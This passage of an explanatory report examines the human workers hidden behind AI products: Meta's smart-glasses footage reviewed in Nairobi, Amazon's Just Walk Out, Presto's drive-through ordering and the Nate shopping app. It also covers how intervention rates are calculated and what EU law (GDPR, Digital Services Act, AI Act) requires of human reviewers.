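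Sama has a reason to defend its record because it has other clients to reassure. It tried to talk to Meta about saving the jobs, so it evidently did not want the contract to end, but this is weak evidence about the quality of its work.

All three accounts could be true. Meta may have treated the interviews as a breach of its confidentiality standards and ended the contract without sending Sama a formal complaint. Sama's quality scores and security audits from before 27 February would help test Meta's explanation. So would knowing who does the work now. If Meta gave another supplier the same footage with the same unreliable blurring, it would be harder to believe that Meta dropped Sama to protect people's privacy.

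HapaKenya mentions speculation that Meta wanted to distance itself from Kenya, where the data protection regulator had begun to investigate. Ending the contract would not stop the regulator from examining what had already happened there.

### Who is responsible for the footage under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, allocates responsibility according to who makes the decisions about personal data. For the glasses, the analysis has five steps:

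1. **Personal data.** The GDPR applies whenever smart glasses record information about an identifiable person, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), which the EU's privacy regulators issued together. Purely personal or household use is exempt. This may protect someone who films their family at home, but not a company that trains AI on the result.
2. **The controller.** A controller decides why and how to use personal data. Meta decided to use recordings to improve its AI and to have people review them. The wearer can also be a controller, and the Hamburg regulator holds wearers responsible for getting bystanders' permission. But makers can't rely on wearers to meet the makers' own duties, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*.
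3. **The processor.** A processor handles data on a controller's instructions. Sama fits this description if it used the footage only as Meta told it to. The GDPR requires a contract between the two, and the processor must warn the controller if it thinks an instruction breaks the law.
4. **A legal basis.** Meta needs a lawful reason to use the footage, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the rights of the people in it. The Hamburg regulator concluded that Meta will usually lack one for training AI on recordings of bystanders, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026). The rules are stricter still for data about someone's sex life or health.
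5. **The transfer.** Personal data must keep a similar level of protection when it leaves Europe. The European Commission can declare that a country's laws are good enough, in what is called an adequacy decision. Otherwise, the sender usually has to sign standard contract clauses with the recipient and check that local law will not undermine them. Letting someone in Kenya view footage on a server elsewhere also counts as a transfer.

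Kenya has no adequacy decision from the EU. Talks began in May 2024 and have advanced but not finished, according to Msafiri, in *Kassait wins global privacy award*. Meta could still lawfully send data to Sama under the standard clauses, but the clauses would not make up for a missing legal basis. The Decoder reports that Meta's privacy policy justifies worldwide transfers by saying that Meta operates globally. Operating globally explains why Meta transfers data, but it is not a legal ground for doing so.

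It is not clear how much of the footage came under European law. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the Austrian privacy group noyb, said that if the practice occurred in Europe, Meta lacked both transparency and a legal basis. Petra Wierup, a lawyer at Sweden's data protection authority, said that a data controller can't weaken people's protection by using subcontractors in other countries.

The law may soon become more favourable to Meta. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage to Train AI* that EU governments support changes that would recognise legitimate interest as a basis for training AI and drop an unconditional right to object. Even if these changes become law, Meta could find it difficult to argue that its interest in a better assistant outweighs the privacy of someone undressing.

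### Where the inquiries stand

Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on 31 March 2026 that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative. No outcome appears to be public. Immaculate Kassait, the commissioner who opened it, is leaving, and parliament must vet her nominated successor, Lydia Chelagat (Ngugi, *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya's Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait*, 2026). Kassait said in November that Kenya's reliance on foreign technology made it hard for the country to negotiate with multinational companies as an equal (allAfrica, *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure*, 2026).

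People filmed in Kenya may also struggle to get compensation through the regulator. In a case about a clinic's security camera, a High Court judge said the Data Protection Act gave the regulator no express power to decide damages. The judge set aside an award of 1.25 million shillings because the clinic had not had a hearing, but left an order about the camera in place (Rijo, 2026, *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*). The regulator will rehear the complaint in January 2027.

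Britain's Information Commissioner's Office wrote to Meta in early March, calling the newspapers' findings "concerning" and asking how Meta handles the footage. The letter is only a request for information, although The Next Web counts it as an investigation. The regulator does not appear to have announced anything since.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission could do the most, because it leads on cross-border cases against Meta in the EU and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. ITPro's *Irish DPC threatens probe over Facebook's Ray-Ban smart glasses* reports that it raised concerns about covert recording when the first Ray-Ban glasses came out in 2021. There is no sign of a formal inquiry into the footage reviewed in Nairobi. Hamburg's findings put some pressure on the Irish regulator but do not bind it.

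On 4 December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several technology companies had agreed not to train AI on private messages. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) does not mention glasses, but the commission's concern for people who don't know that someone else's AI tool can read their messages would apply equally to people who don't know that someone else's glasses are filming them.

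Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu filed a US class action against Meta and the glasses' maker, Luxottica of America, on 4 March. They say the companies failed to disclose that footage went to human reviewers in Kenya. The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026) reports that the claimants extended the case to bystanders on 31 August. No court appears to have ruled on the claims. Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* reports that two Democratic senators have also opened an inquiry into whether Meta trains AI on sensitive images of people who never consented.

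Unlike the wearers, the American bystanders did not buy the glasses, so they can't claim that Meta's advertising misled them into a purchase. But they also never accepted the terms that mention manual review, so Meta can't argue that they agreed to it.

### Suing as the person filmed or as the annotator

Meta's main defence in the Kenyan employment cases is that the moderators worked for another company, but outsourcing gives it no such defence under the GDPR. If Sama handled the footage on Meta's instructions, that helps show that Meta was the controller.

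| | Person filmed in the EU | Annotator in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for holding Meta responsible | It decided how to use the footage | It controlled the work closely enough to count as an employer |
| Where they can sue Meta | Their home country or Ireland | Kenya, if a court follows the 2024 appeal ruling |
| Hardest thing to prove | That Meta's reviewers received footage of them | That Meta owed them an employer's duties |

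The filmed person has other advantages. They can complain to their national regulator for free and claim compensation for distress as well as lost money, though they must prove the harm. If Meta and Sama used the EU's standard clauses, the filmed person could also enforce many of those clauses directly, even though they never signed them. The annotators have no equivalent right to enforce the working-conditions terms in Meta's supplier contracts.

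But people who are filmed can't do anything about the footage unless they know it exists. The woman in the bedroom may never learn that a stranger in Nairobi watched her undress. She could ask Meta for a copy of any data it holds about her, but Meta may have no practical way to find her in a clip stored under her husband's account, especially if her face has been blurred to protect her privacy.

Annotators know who employed them and what they saw, and more than a thousand of them can compare their accounts. They are also probably the best witnesses for the people in the footage, but their confidentiality agreements discourage them from giving evidence and they cannot contact those people.

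Privacy law therefore gives people who are filmed a better way, in principle, to hold Meta accountable, but few are likely to be able to use it without help. A regulator could use the law much more effectively because regulators can demand Meta's records without first finding a victim.

### Confidentiality and dependence on one client

Sama's annotators had signed extensive non-disclosure agreements. Cameras covered the office, and staff could not bring in phones. These rules partly protect the people in the footage, since leaking a sex video would do far more harm than a single annotator watching it. The GDPR requires a processor's staff to keep personal data confidential.

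A company can forbid annotators to describe a particular person's video and still let them report that the blurring often fails. Sama's annotators seem to have had little freedom to report such problems. They told the newspapers that anyone who asked questions risked losing their job. The Next Web says they had no way to flag footage that seemed to show people filmed without their consent. That claim needs confirmation, because the same article gets other details wrong, including the date of the moderators' PTSD diagnoses.

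This matters for oversight because annotators see what Meta's privacy filter lets through. If they can't report it, Meta loses the easiest way to find out where the filter fails. But their silence can't be the only reason the problem lasted, because at least one former Meta employee also knew the software missed faces.

Sama also depended on Meta, whose contract supported a large share of its Nairobi workforce, according to TechCabal. A manager in that position may see an annotator's complaint as a threat to the contract, even if the client would benefit from hearing it.

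Meta's decision can discourage other workers even if Meta did not intend it as retaliation. Annotators at other suppliers can see that some of Sama's staff told journalists about a privacy failure, and that over a thousand people were out of work within two months. Anyone who thinks of reporting a fault now has to consider their colleagues' jobs as well as their own.

Employment law offers little protection against this. If Sama dismissed a worker for talking to a journalist, the worker could challenge the dismissal, but these workers lost their jobs because a client ended a contract, which companies are normally free to do. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who work for a company's suppliers and report breaches of data protection law, but it is unclear whether an annotator in Nairobi could rely on it.

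## Shops, drive-throughs and apps sold as automatic

Meta's terms of service mentioned that people might review what its smart glasses recorded. By contrast, Presto, which sells voice ordering for drive-through restaurants, told investors that its product eliminated human order taking. The founder of the shopping app Nate allegedly told the company's investors that the app bought things without human help. According to American regulators, contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere handled most of the orders in both cases. Amazon faced a similar accusation over its Just Walk Out shops, but the evidence is weaker.

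### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

In a Just Walk Out shop, customers pick up what they want and leave without stopping at a till. Cameras and weight sensors record what each customer takes, software matches the goods to the customer, and Amazon sends a receipt after they have left. In April 2024 Amazon announced it was removing the system from 30 of its American grocery shops.

The news revived a May 2023 report by The Information that, as of mid-2022, Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India labelling images and video to train the software and double-checking some purchases. Amazon disputed the number but acknowledged both kinds of work. The report went viral only in April 2024, when its figures were almost two years old.

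According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, Amazon's cashier-free system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, while the company was aiming for 20 to 50. Other accounts say that people reviewed 700 of every 1,000 sales, which is a stronger claim because one large basket might need several reviews.

Amazon (2024) denied that the system relied on people watching from afar, and said that its staff did not watch live video to produce receipts. This does not rule out staff checking recorded clips before a receipt goes out. Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice-president who helped to invent the system, confirmed that they do so in an interview for *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech* (Del Rey, 2024). The software estimates how likely it is to be right about who took what, and a person may verify the sale if that estimate is too low. Staff also check some sales that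 only just passed. Kumar said that people reviewed a very small percentage of sales in this way, but would not give the number.

Kumar explained the figure of 700 by saying that Amazon had labelled a large share of the early sales in its bigger shops to train the software, after sending out the receipts. He thought 700 sounded high and said the figure probably combined labelling with checks on receipts.

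If a customer picks up two yoghurts and puts one back, but the software misses the return, a reviewer who sees the clip before the receipt goes out can prevent the wrong charge. Labelling the same clip a week later helps the software recognise the next returned yoghurt, but by then the customer has paid for two.

The 700 figure therefore does not show that people in India were secretly running the tills. Kumar's account does not rule out heavy reliance on them either, because Amazon has not published how many reviews took place before the receipt was issued or how often the reviewers were right. The shops' accuracy could have depended on the reviewers even if they checked few sales. Amazon still supplies the technology, and a college in Washington state was adding it in September, according to VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus*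 (2026).

### Presto's drive-through orders

At restaurants using Presto's own technology, customers spoke to an automated voice, but a person usually entered the order. Software transcribed their words onto the screen of an agent in a country such as the Philippines or India. The agent typed the order into the restaurant's system, and software read the confirmation aloud. Customers would have had little reason to suspect that a person was involved.

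The US Securities and Exchange Commission described this arrangement in its *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025). The first version of Presto's technology, which restaurants began using in September 2022, needed an agent for every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, needed one for about 70% of orders until at least December 2023.

In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that its product eliminated human order taking. It also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. These rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order that an agent in Manila had typed in full could count as "non-intervention".

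Some of Presto's executives saw the problem, and in January 2023 one objected that the company was advertising its AI's accuracy to investors without disclosing that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Another company, Hi Auto, supplied the AI used at Presto's largest voice customer, and the SEC found that Presto had misled investors by calling it "our technology".

As late as August 2023, Presto publicly claimed to take more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*. It corrected its filings only after learning that the SEC was investigating. In November 2023 it disclosed that over 70% of orders needed an agent. A month later it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that agents handled every order at most of the others.

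According to the December filing, restaurant staff had to step in on an average of 15% of orders across all restaurants using Presto's own technology, even though a remote agent had usually entered the order already. This is a rough measure of how well the arrangement worked, because some interventions may have corrected an agent's mistake, while others could have followed a speech-recognition error or a customer's change of mind.

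Presto's executives seem to have thought the agents made the product more accurate. One wrote in January 2022 that accuracy could reach 95% or more "with humans". This was a forecast, but it suggests that the offshore workers compensated for weak software.

On 14 January 2025 the SEC ordered Presto not to break the same rules again. Presto agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings, and paid no fine (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*). The SEC said it had considered Presto's financial condition and cooperation.

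By then Presto had sold its assets to investors led by Remus Capital, who put in $18 million. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that the renamed business, Presto Phoenix, kept its team, customers and voice product.

### The shopping app Nate

Nate promised that users could buy from any shopping website with a single tap. If a user wanted a pair of trainers, Nate's AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the delivery and payment details, and confirm the order.

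In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed purchases by hand (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Each charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

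The SEC sued Saniger at the same time. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he raised over $42 million by misleading investors. On 11 June 2021 an employee allegedly confirmed to him that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate finished raising about $34 million of the total that month, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

One investor tested the app by buying something before investing, and the purchase appeared to work. The SEC says that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to complete test orders by hand. He also allegedly gave them potential investors' email addresses so that staff would process those people's later orders promptly. If so, a successful test purchase did not show that the app was automated.

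Saniger allegedly restricted access to Nate's automation figures and called them a trade secret, so most employees could not have warned investors. Nate's dependence on human workers became harder to hide when a natural disaster in the Philippines caused a backlog of purchases. Nate then opened a second call centre in Romania, The National (2025) reports.

Nate automated some purchases from autumn 2021, using bots that could buy only from websites they had been trained on. Saniger had earlier told investors that bots crashed whenever a shop changed its design. The near-zero automation rate therefore applies only to the period when Nate raised its money.

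In June 2022, The Information questioned Nate's use of AI. Nate then failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and can live in Spain while free on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). No verdict appears to be public, and the allegations remain unproven.

### Calculating an intervention rate

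An intervention rate is the share of cases in which a person helped the system:

intervention rate = cases in which a person intervened ÷ all cases

Both numbers depend on choices that a company can make in its own favour. Suppose Presto's restaurants took 10,000 orders in a week, 1,000 of them at restaurants testing the newer version. At the rates Presto eventually disclosed, agents would have entered 700 orders at the test restaurants and all 9,000 at the others. Restaurant staff would have stepped in on 1,500.

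| What the company counts | Calculation | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Help from remote agents, at all restaurants | 9,700 ÷ 10,000 | 97% |
| Help from remote agents, at test restaurants only | 700 ÷ 1,000 | 70% |
| Help from restaurant staff, at all restaurants | 1,500 ÷ 10,000 | 15% |

Using only the test restaurants as the denominator lowers the rate from 97% to 70%, although the agents do the same work. Presto's November 2023 disclosure was flawed because it did not explain which restaurants the 70% referred to. Its earlier claims were more misleading because they left the agents out of the numerator.

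Amazon could report its 700 reviews per 1,000 sales in several ways too. If each reviewed sale needed two reviews, people would have looked at 350 sales, or 35%. If customers bought ten items at a time, Amazon could instead report 700 reviews of 10,000 items, or 7%. If only 50 of the reviews happened before the receipt went out, each for a different sale, the rate for live decisions would be 5%. All of these figures could be correct, but only the last would measure how often a person checked a customer's bill before the customer got it.

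In February 2020 an investor asked Saniger how often a person needed to get involved. He answered that, leaving aside problems such as declined cards and sold-out goods, "success" ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the websites his target customers used most. Leaving out orders with such problems would reduce the total, but if software completed almost none of the purchases, as the SEC alleges, no reasonable exclusions could produce an automation rate of 93%.

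A company that publishes a rate of human intervention should say which workers it counts, which cases it included, and whether the help came before the customer was affected. Waymo has not disclosed how often its robotaxis' remote assistants intervene.

Buyers need the error rate of the finished service as well as the intervention rate, preferably with separate figures for cases a person handled and cases the system handled alone. A company could reach an intervention rate of zero by sending out every bill unchecked, including the wrong ones, and a high rate is not necessarily bad for customers if the workers catch mistakes.

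### Why investors had a remedy

American securities law bans companies from obtaining money for shares through false or misleading statements about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Under the provision the SEC used against Presto, it had to prove only negligence, not intent to deceive. To show that the facts were important, the SEC cited an analyst who covered Presto's shares and had not known how many orders people handled until the company disclosed it in November 2023.

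Investors care whether a service is automated because software can serve more customers at little extra cost, while a company that needs a person for every order must keep hiring as it grows. The National reports that Nate told investors it could expand because its service ran without human involvement.

The workers' location made no difference to either case. The US Supreme Court held in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) that the main anti-fraud provision of US securities law covers shares listed on American exchanges and other share sales in the United States. Presto's shares traded on Nasdaq, and Nate sold its shares from Manhattan. Facebook's moderators in Nairobi, by contrast, spent more than two years establishing that a Kenyan court could hear their claims against Meta.

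Securities law protects investors from being misled about the work but does nothing to improve the work itself. Presto could have kept using offshore agents for every order, at any wage its contracts allowed, if it had accurately told investors it was doing so. It could also have set the agents harsher targets without breaking the rules in the SEC's order.

Even investors, who have a legal remedy, may not get their money back. The order against Presto included no compensation. The SEC wants Saniger to give up any profits from the alleged fraud and pay penalties, but Nate no longer exists and returned nothing to its shareholders. Investors can also sue for fraud themselves, but they must prove that the defendant knowingly or recklessly made a false statement and that the statement caused their loss.

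### Customers with a wrong bill or order

If Amazon charges a customer for a yoghurt they put back, they can ask for a refund, whether a reviewer in India or a camera made the mistake. If Amazon refused, American law would let the customer dispute the charge with their credit card company, normally within 60 days of the statement. Someone who receives the wrong burger has a similarly simple claim against the restaurant. Few people would sue over such small amounts, but a mistake about an allergen could lead to a serious injury claim. The records of what the customer said and what the agent typed would then be important evidence.

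Customers have a harder time claiming compensation just because a company falsely described its service as automatic. Most American states let consumers sue over deceptive advertising, but the consumers generally have to show some harm. A Nate user who received the right trainers at the right price would struggle to show any. The user might have a better complaint about privacy, because contractors who filled in orders by hand may have seen addresses and payment details that the user meant only for software.

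Privacy law may also help people who order by voice. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), a federal judge in California allowed a customer who phoned Domino's to pursue a claim against the company whose AI took the call. California law restricts outside companies from listening in without consent and provides for damages of $5,000 per violation, even without proof of financial loss. A drive-through customer might make a similar argument, although someone speaking into a loudspeaker in a car park can expect less privacy than someone on the phone.

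Regulators can act where individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, can pursue companies for deceptive claims about AI. In February 2025 it finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the limits of its service. That case concerned untested claims about the software's abilities, but the same ban on deception would apply to a false claim that no people were involved. The commission would have to show that the claim was likely to affect consumers' choices, which might be difficult for a fast-food order because many customers don't care who types it.

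The restaurants that bought Presto's system had more at stake because they were paying for automation. Their claims would depend on their contracts and what Presto had told them. In October 2022, a senior executive advised colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers because it wrongly implied nobody was supervising. Some restaurants may therefore have known more than investors.

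### What the workers could claim

The order takers and purchasing assistants have no claim as investors unless they bought shares, and a false statement to shareholders does not entitle workers to higher pay. They would have to rely on employment law or their contracts, for example to recover unpaid wages. The SEC's documents do not describe the workers' pay, hours or targets, so it is unclear whether they have anything to claim.

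Presto's workers would have one advantage over Facebook's moderators in Nairobi, because the SEC found that Presto itself had "hired, trained, and supervised" them, as an employer does. But Presto did not admit the findings, and the order states that they do not bind anyone in other proceedings, so a worker in Manila would have to prove them again.

Workers could also earn money by reporting the deception. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and people outside the United States can qualify. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop whistleblowers from contacting the SEC. A tip about Presto would have earned nothing, because the SEC imposed no penalty.

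Reporting would still be risky. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York held that American whistleblower protection did not cover a Taiwanese man who said Siemens's Chinese subsidiary had fired him for reporting corruption. An order taker in Manila could therefore qualify for a reward from the SEC but have no claim under the same American law if the company fired them for speaking up.

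## European rules on the human reviewer

American securities law barred Presto from hiding its order takers, but did not require the company to have any. Three European laws require a person to take part in certain decisions or be able to override them. The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, covers automated decisions about individuals; the Digital Services Act covers complaints about content moderation; and the AI Act covers AI systems it classes as high-risk. None of them requires the reviewer to be in Europe or employed by the company that owes the duty.

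### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic loan refusal is the standard example. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person expressly consents, a contract makes the decision necessary, or EU or national law authorises it. A company that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

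A bank can therefore have a person decide each application with help from software, in which case Article 22 does not apply, or let the software decide and provide a reviewer for customers who object. Either way, the person must genuinely review the case, or the bank could avoid the law by paying someone to click "confirm".

Europe's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that meaningful human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum review time, but the reviewer needs enough time to read that data.

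Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, adds that reviewers must actually use their power to change the result. Helping to train the software does not count as review, so a bank could not satisfy Article 22 by pointing to annotators in Kenya who had labelled its training data.

Helbing also writes that software which only supports a human decision falls outside Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Having a bank employee make the final decision may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22 if the employee nearly always follows the score.

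In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's dismissal of drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Uber said that a remote team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The court did not object to the team's location, but it found the team's involvement little more than symbolic, in part because Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had.

Britain has since put the idea into law. Its rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

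The bank is the data controller, so it is liable under the GDPR even if an outsourcing firm supplies the reviewer. If that reviewer is outside Europe, the rules on data transfers also apply. An individual reviewer who follows instructions is not liable under the regulation.

### Complaints about moderation

The Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms complain about moderation decisions, including decisions to leave a reported post up. Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not "solely on the basis of ...".

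This requirement is weaker than it first appears, because qualified staff must supervise the decisions but the act does not say that they must make each one. Nor does it define "appropriately qualified". A platform could argue that it complies if software proposes an answer, a contractor approves it and a qualified manager checks a sample. Whether that is enough would depend on how much the contractor and the manager actually do.

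Speed gives a rough indication of how platforms handle complaints. In the second half of 2025, Instagram settled half of its complaints within 12 minutes, while X took a median of more than four days. The figures come from *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, part of a Danish ministry. The centre notes that the platforms' reports do not show whether people or algorithms reviewed the complaints.

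KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the independent audits that the act requires, for 21 large platforms and two search engines. It found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, especially the complaint-handling duties in Article 20. The European Commission has also made a preliminary finding that Meta's system for challenging decisions breaks the act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

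The platform is responsible for a breach regardless of who employs its moderators. The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and users can claim compensation for losses.

### What platforms report

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on their moderation, including how they train and support moderators, how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also report twice a year how many moderators they have for each official EU language, and what qualifications those moderators have. Both articles require accuracy figures for automated tools, but not for human moderators.

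The Commission introduced standard templates in July 2025, and platforms published the first reports using them in February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci checked the reports of eight social media platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). The table combines their figures on software with the Danish centre's figures on moderators and complaints. Precision is the share of the software's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of all violations that the software detects.

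| July–December 2025 | EU languages with moderators (of 24) | Danish-speaking moderators | Complaints that led to a reversal | Software precision | Software recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 23 | 25, shared with Instagram | 30% | 96.0% | 52.0% |
| TikTok | 22 | 11 | 46% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 9 | 0 | 6% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube | 23 | 24 | 27% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

The recall figures can't all measure the same thing. YouTube's figure would mean that its software misses more than 99% of violations. X reports almost perfect recall, yet its users report more illegal content per head than users of the other seven platforms. To measure recall, a platform has to estimate how many violations nobody caught, and the result depends heavily on which posts it samples.

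X's low reversal rate is no better evidence of accuracy. According to the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, three-quarters of the complaints X received never reached a decision.

TikTok reported having 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). Software made 94.1% of TikTok's removals without human review, according to Social Media Today.

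Neither comparison of the platforms' reports gives the share of reviewers who are outsourced at any platform. Meta says it uses vendors but doesn't say how many of its reviewers work for them.

### Meta's figures by language

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025. For each language, it gives the number of reviewers and an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions, such as removals, that Facebook later reversed. The reviewers work on both Facebook and Instagram, but the overturn rates are for Facebook alone.

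| Language | Reviewers | Automated actions later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% |
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 9.7% |
| Danish | 23 | 16.2% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |

Languages with more reviewers do not have lower error rates. Irish has no reviewers and one of the lowest rates, but this does not show that Facebook's software understands Irish well. Facebook counts a mistake only if it restores the post. Irish speakers may complain less often, or Meta may have nobody who can recognise when they are right. Meta acknowledges that this count misses some errors and includes some posts restored for other reasons.

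Meta gives an overall rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined, which is lower than Facebook's rate for any of the 24 languages. The overall rate probably includes a lot of material that the language figures leave out. Someone who read only the overall rate would underestimate how often Facebook reverses its software's decisions on ordinary posts.

Meta's global figures vary even more. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of enforcement decisions on Facebook were correct at the end of June 2026 and about 9% were wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content. Both figures can be right, because the second is a share of everything people posted, including the hundreds of billions of items that Meta left alone.

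### Who made the mistake

When Facebook restores a post, its report does not show whether software or a person had removed it. The figures for different rules give some indication, because software enforces some rules almost alone and people enforce others. These percentages are calculated from Meta's totals for the first half of 2025:

| Rule | Removals made by software | Complaints that led to restored posts |
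|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity | 94% | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94% |
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |

Complaints succeeded much more often under the rules that software mostly enforces. This suggests that the complaints process corrects many of the software's mistakes and that people make fewer mistakes that an appeal can fix. It could also mean that reviewers are reluctant to overrule colleagues, or that they agree more easily on what counts as nudity than on what counts as bullying. Software may also have decided some of the complaints.

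Users complained about 1.94 million of Facebook's decisions to leave posts up, and Facebook then removed about 10% of the posts. Outside reviewers disagreed with platforms far more often. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under the Digital Services Act, hears disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Euronews (2026) reports that it reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them.

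People are more likely to pursue a dispute when they have a strong case, so the 70% is not an error rate for all such decisions. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that outside bodies decided 52% of disputes against platforms, and the same caveat applies to that figure. It also reports that platforms themselves reversed about 30% of 165 million contested decisions. Outside rulings do not bind the platforms. Facebook received 491 of them in the first half of 2025, 295 of them against it, and reported implementing decisions in 32% of disputes.

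Records of individual decisions don't settle who made a mistake either. Platforms must send the Commission's public database an explanation of each restriction they impose. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their half-yearly reports but did not mark a single decision in the database as fully automated. X marked almost all of its decisions as manual, which the researchers consider implausible because X made them on the day the content appeared.

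### Missing information about moderators

In its report, Meta does not say which countries its reviewers work in. It says its Spanish and Portuguese teams provide "global coverage", so many of the 3,045 Spanish reviewers may work in Latin America and mostly review posts from there. Another 4,600 reviewers worldwide handle content that requires no language skills, such as nudity. A European regulator can't tell from these numbers how many people in Nairobi, Manila or Bogotá review posts by Europeans.

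The reports also leave out how long reviewers spend on each decision. Moderators in Nairobi described a target of about 50 seconds. The median times that platforms publish include the wait in a queue, so a reviewer may have spent only 20 seconds on a complaint that took an hour to settle. The Danish centre adds that few reports show whether moderators work full time, and that some platforms count a moderator who speaks three languages three times. The templates set a minimum of upper-intermediate (B2) proficiency for each language a moderator is counted under, but someone at that level may still miss slang or irony.

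Meta says it regularly audits random samples of its reviewers' decisions, but its report gives no results, either overall or for individual review centres.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act has the most detailed requirements for human oversight, but they apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used to judge creditworthiness, select job applicants, mark exams or assess asylum claims. Content moderation is not among them, so the requirements would not have helped Facebook's moderators or the people whose posts they judged.

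The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and interpret its output correctly. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system. If a system identifies someone from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

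Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the rule that they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, which seems to allow outsourcing. A bank that outsources the oversight is still the deployer if it uses the system under its own authority. Moving the work abroad does not avoid the act, which also covers foreign deployers if the system's output is used in the EU.

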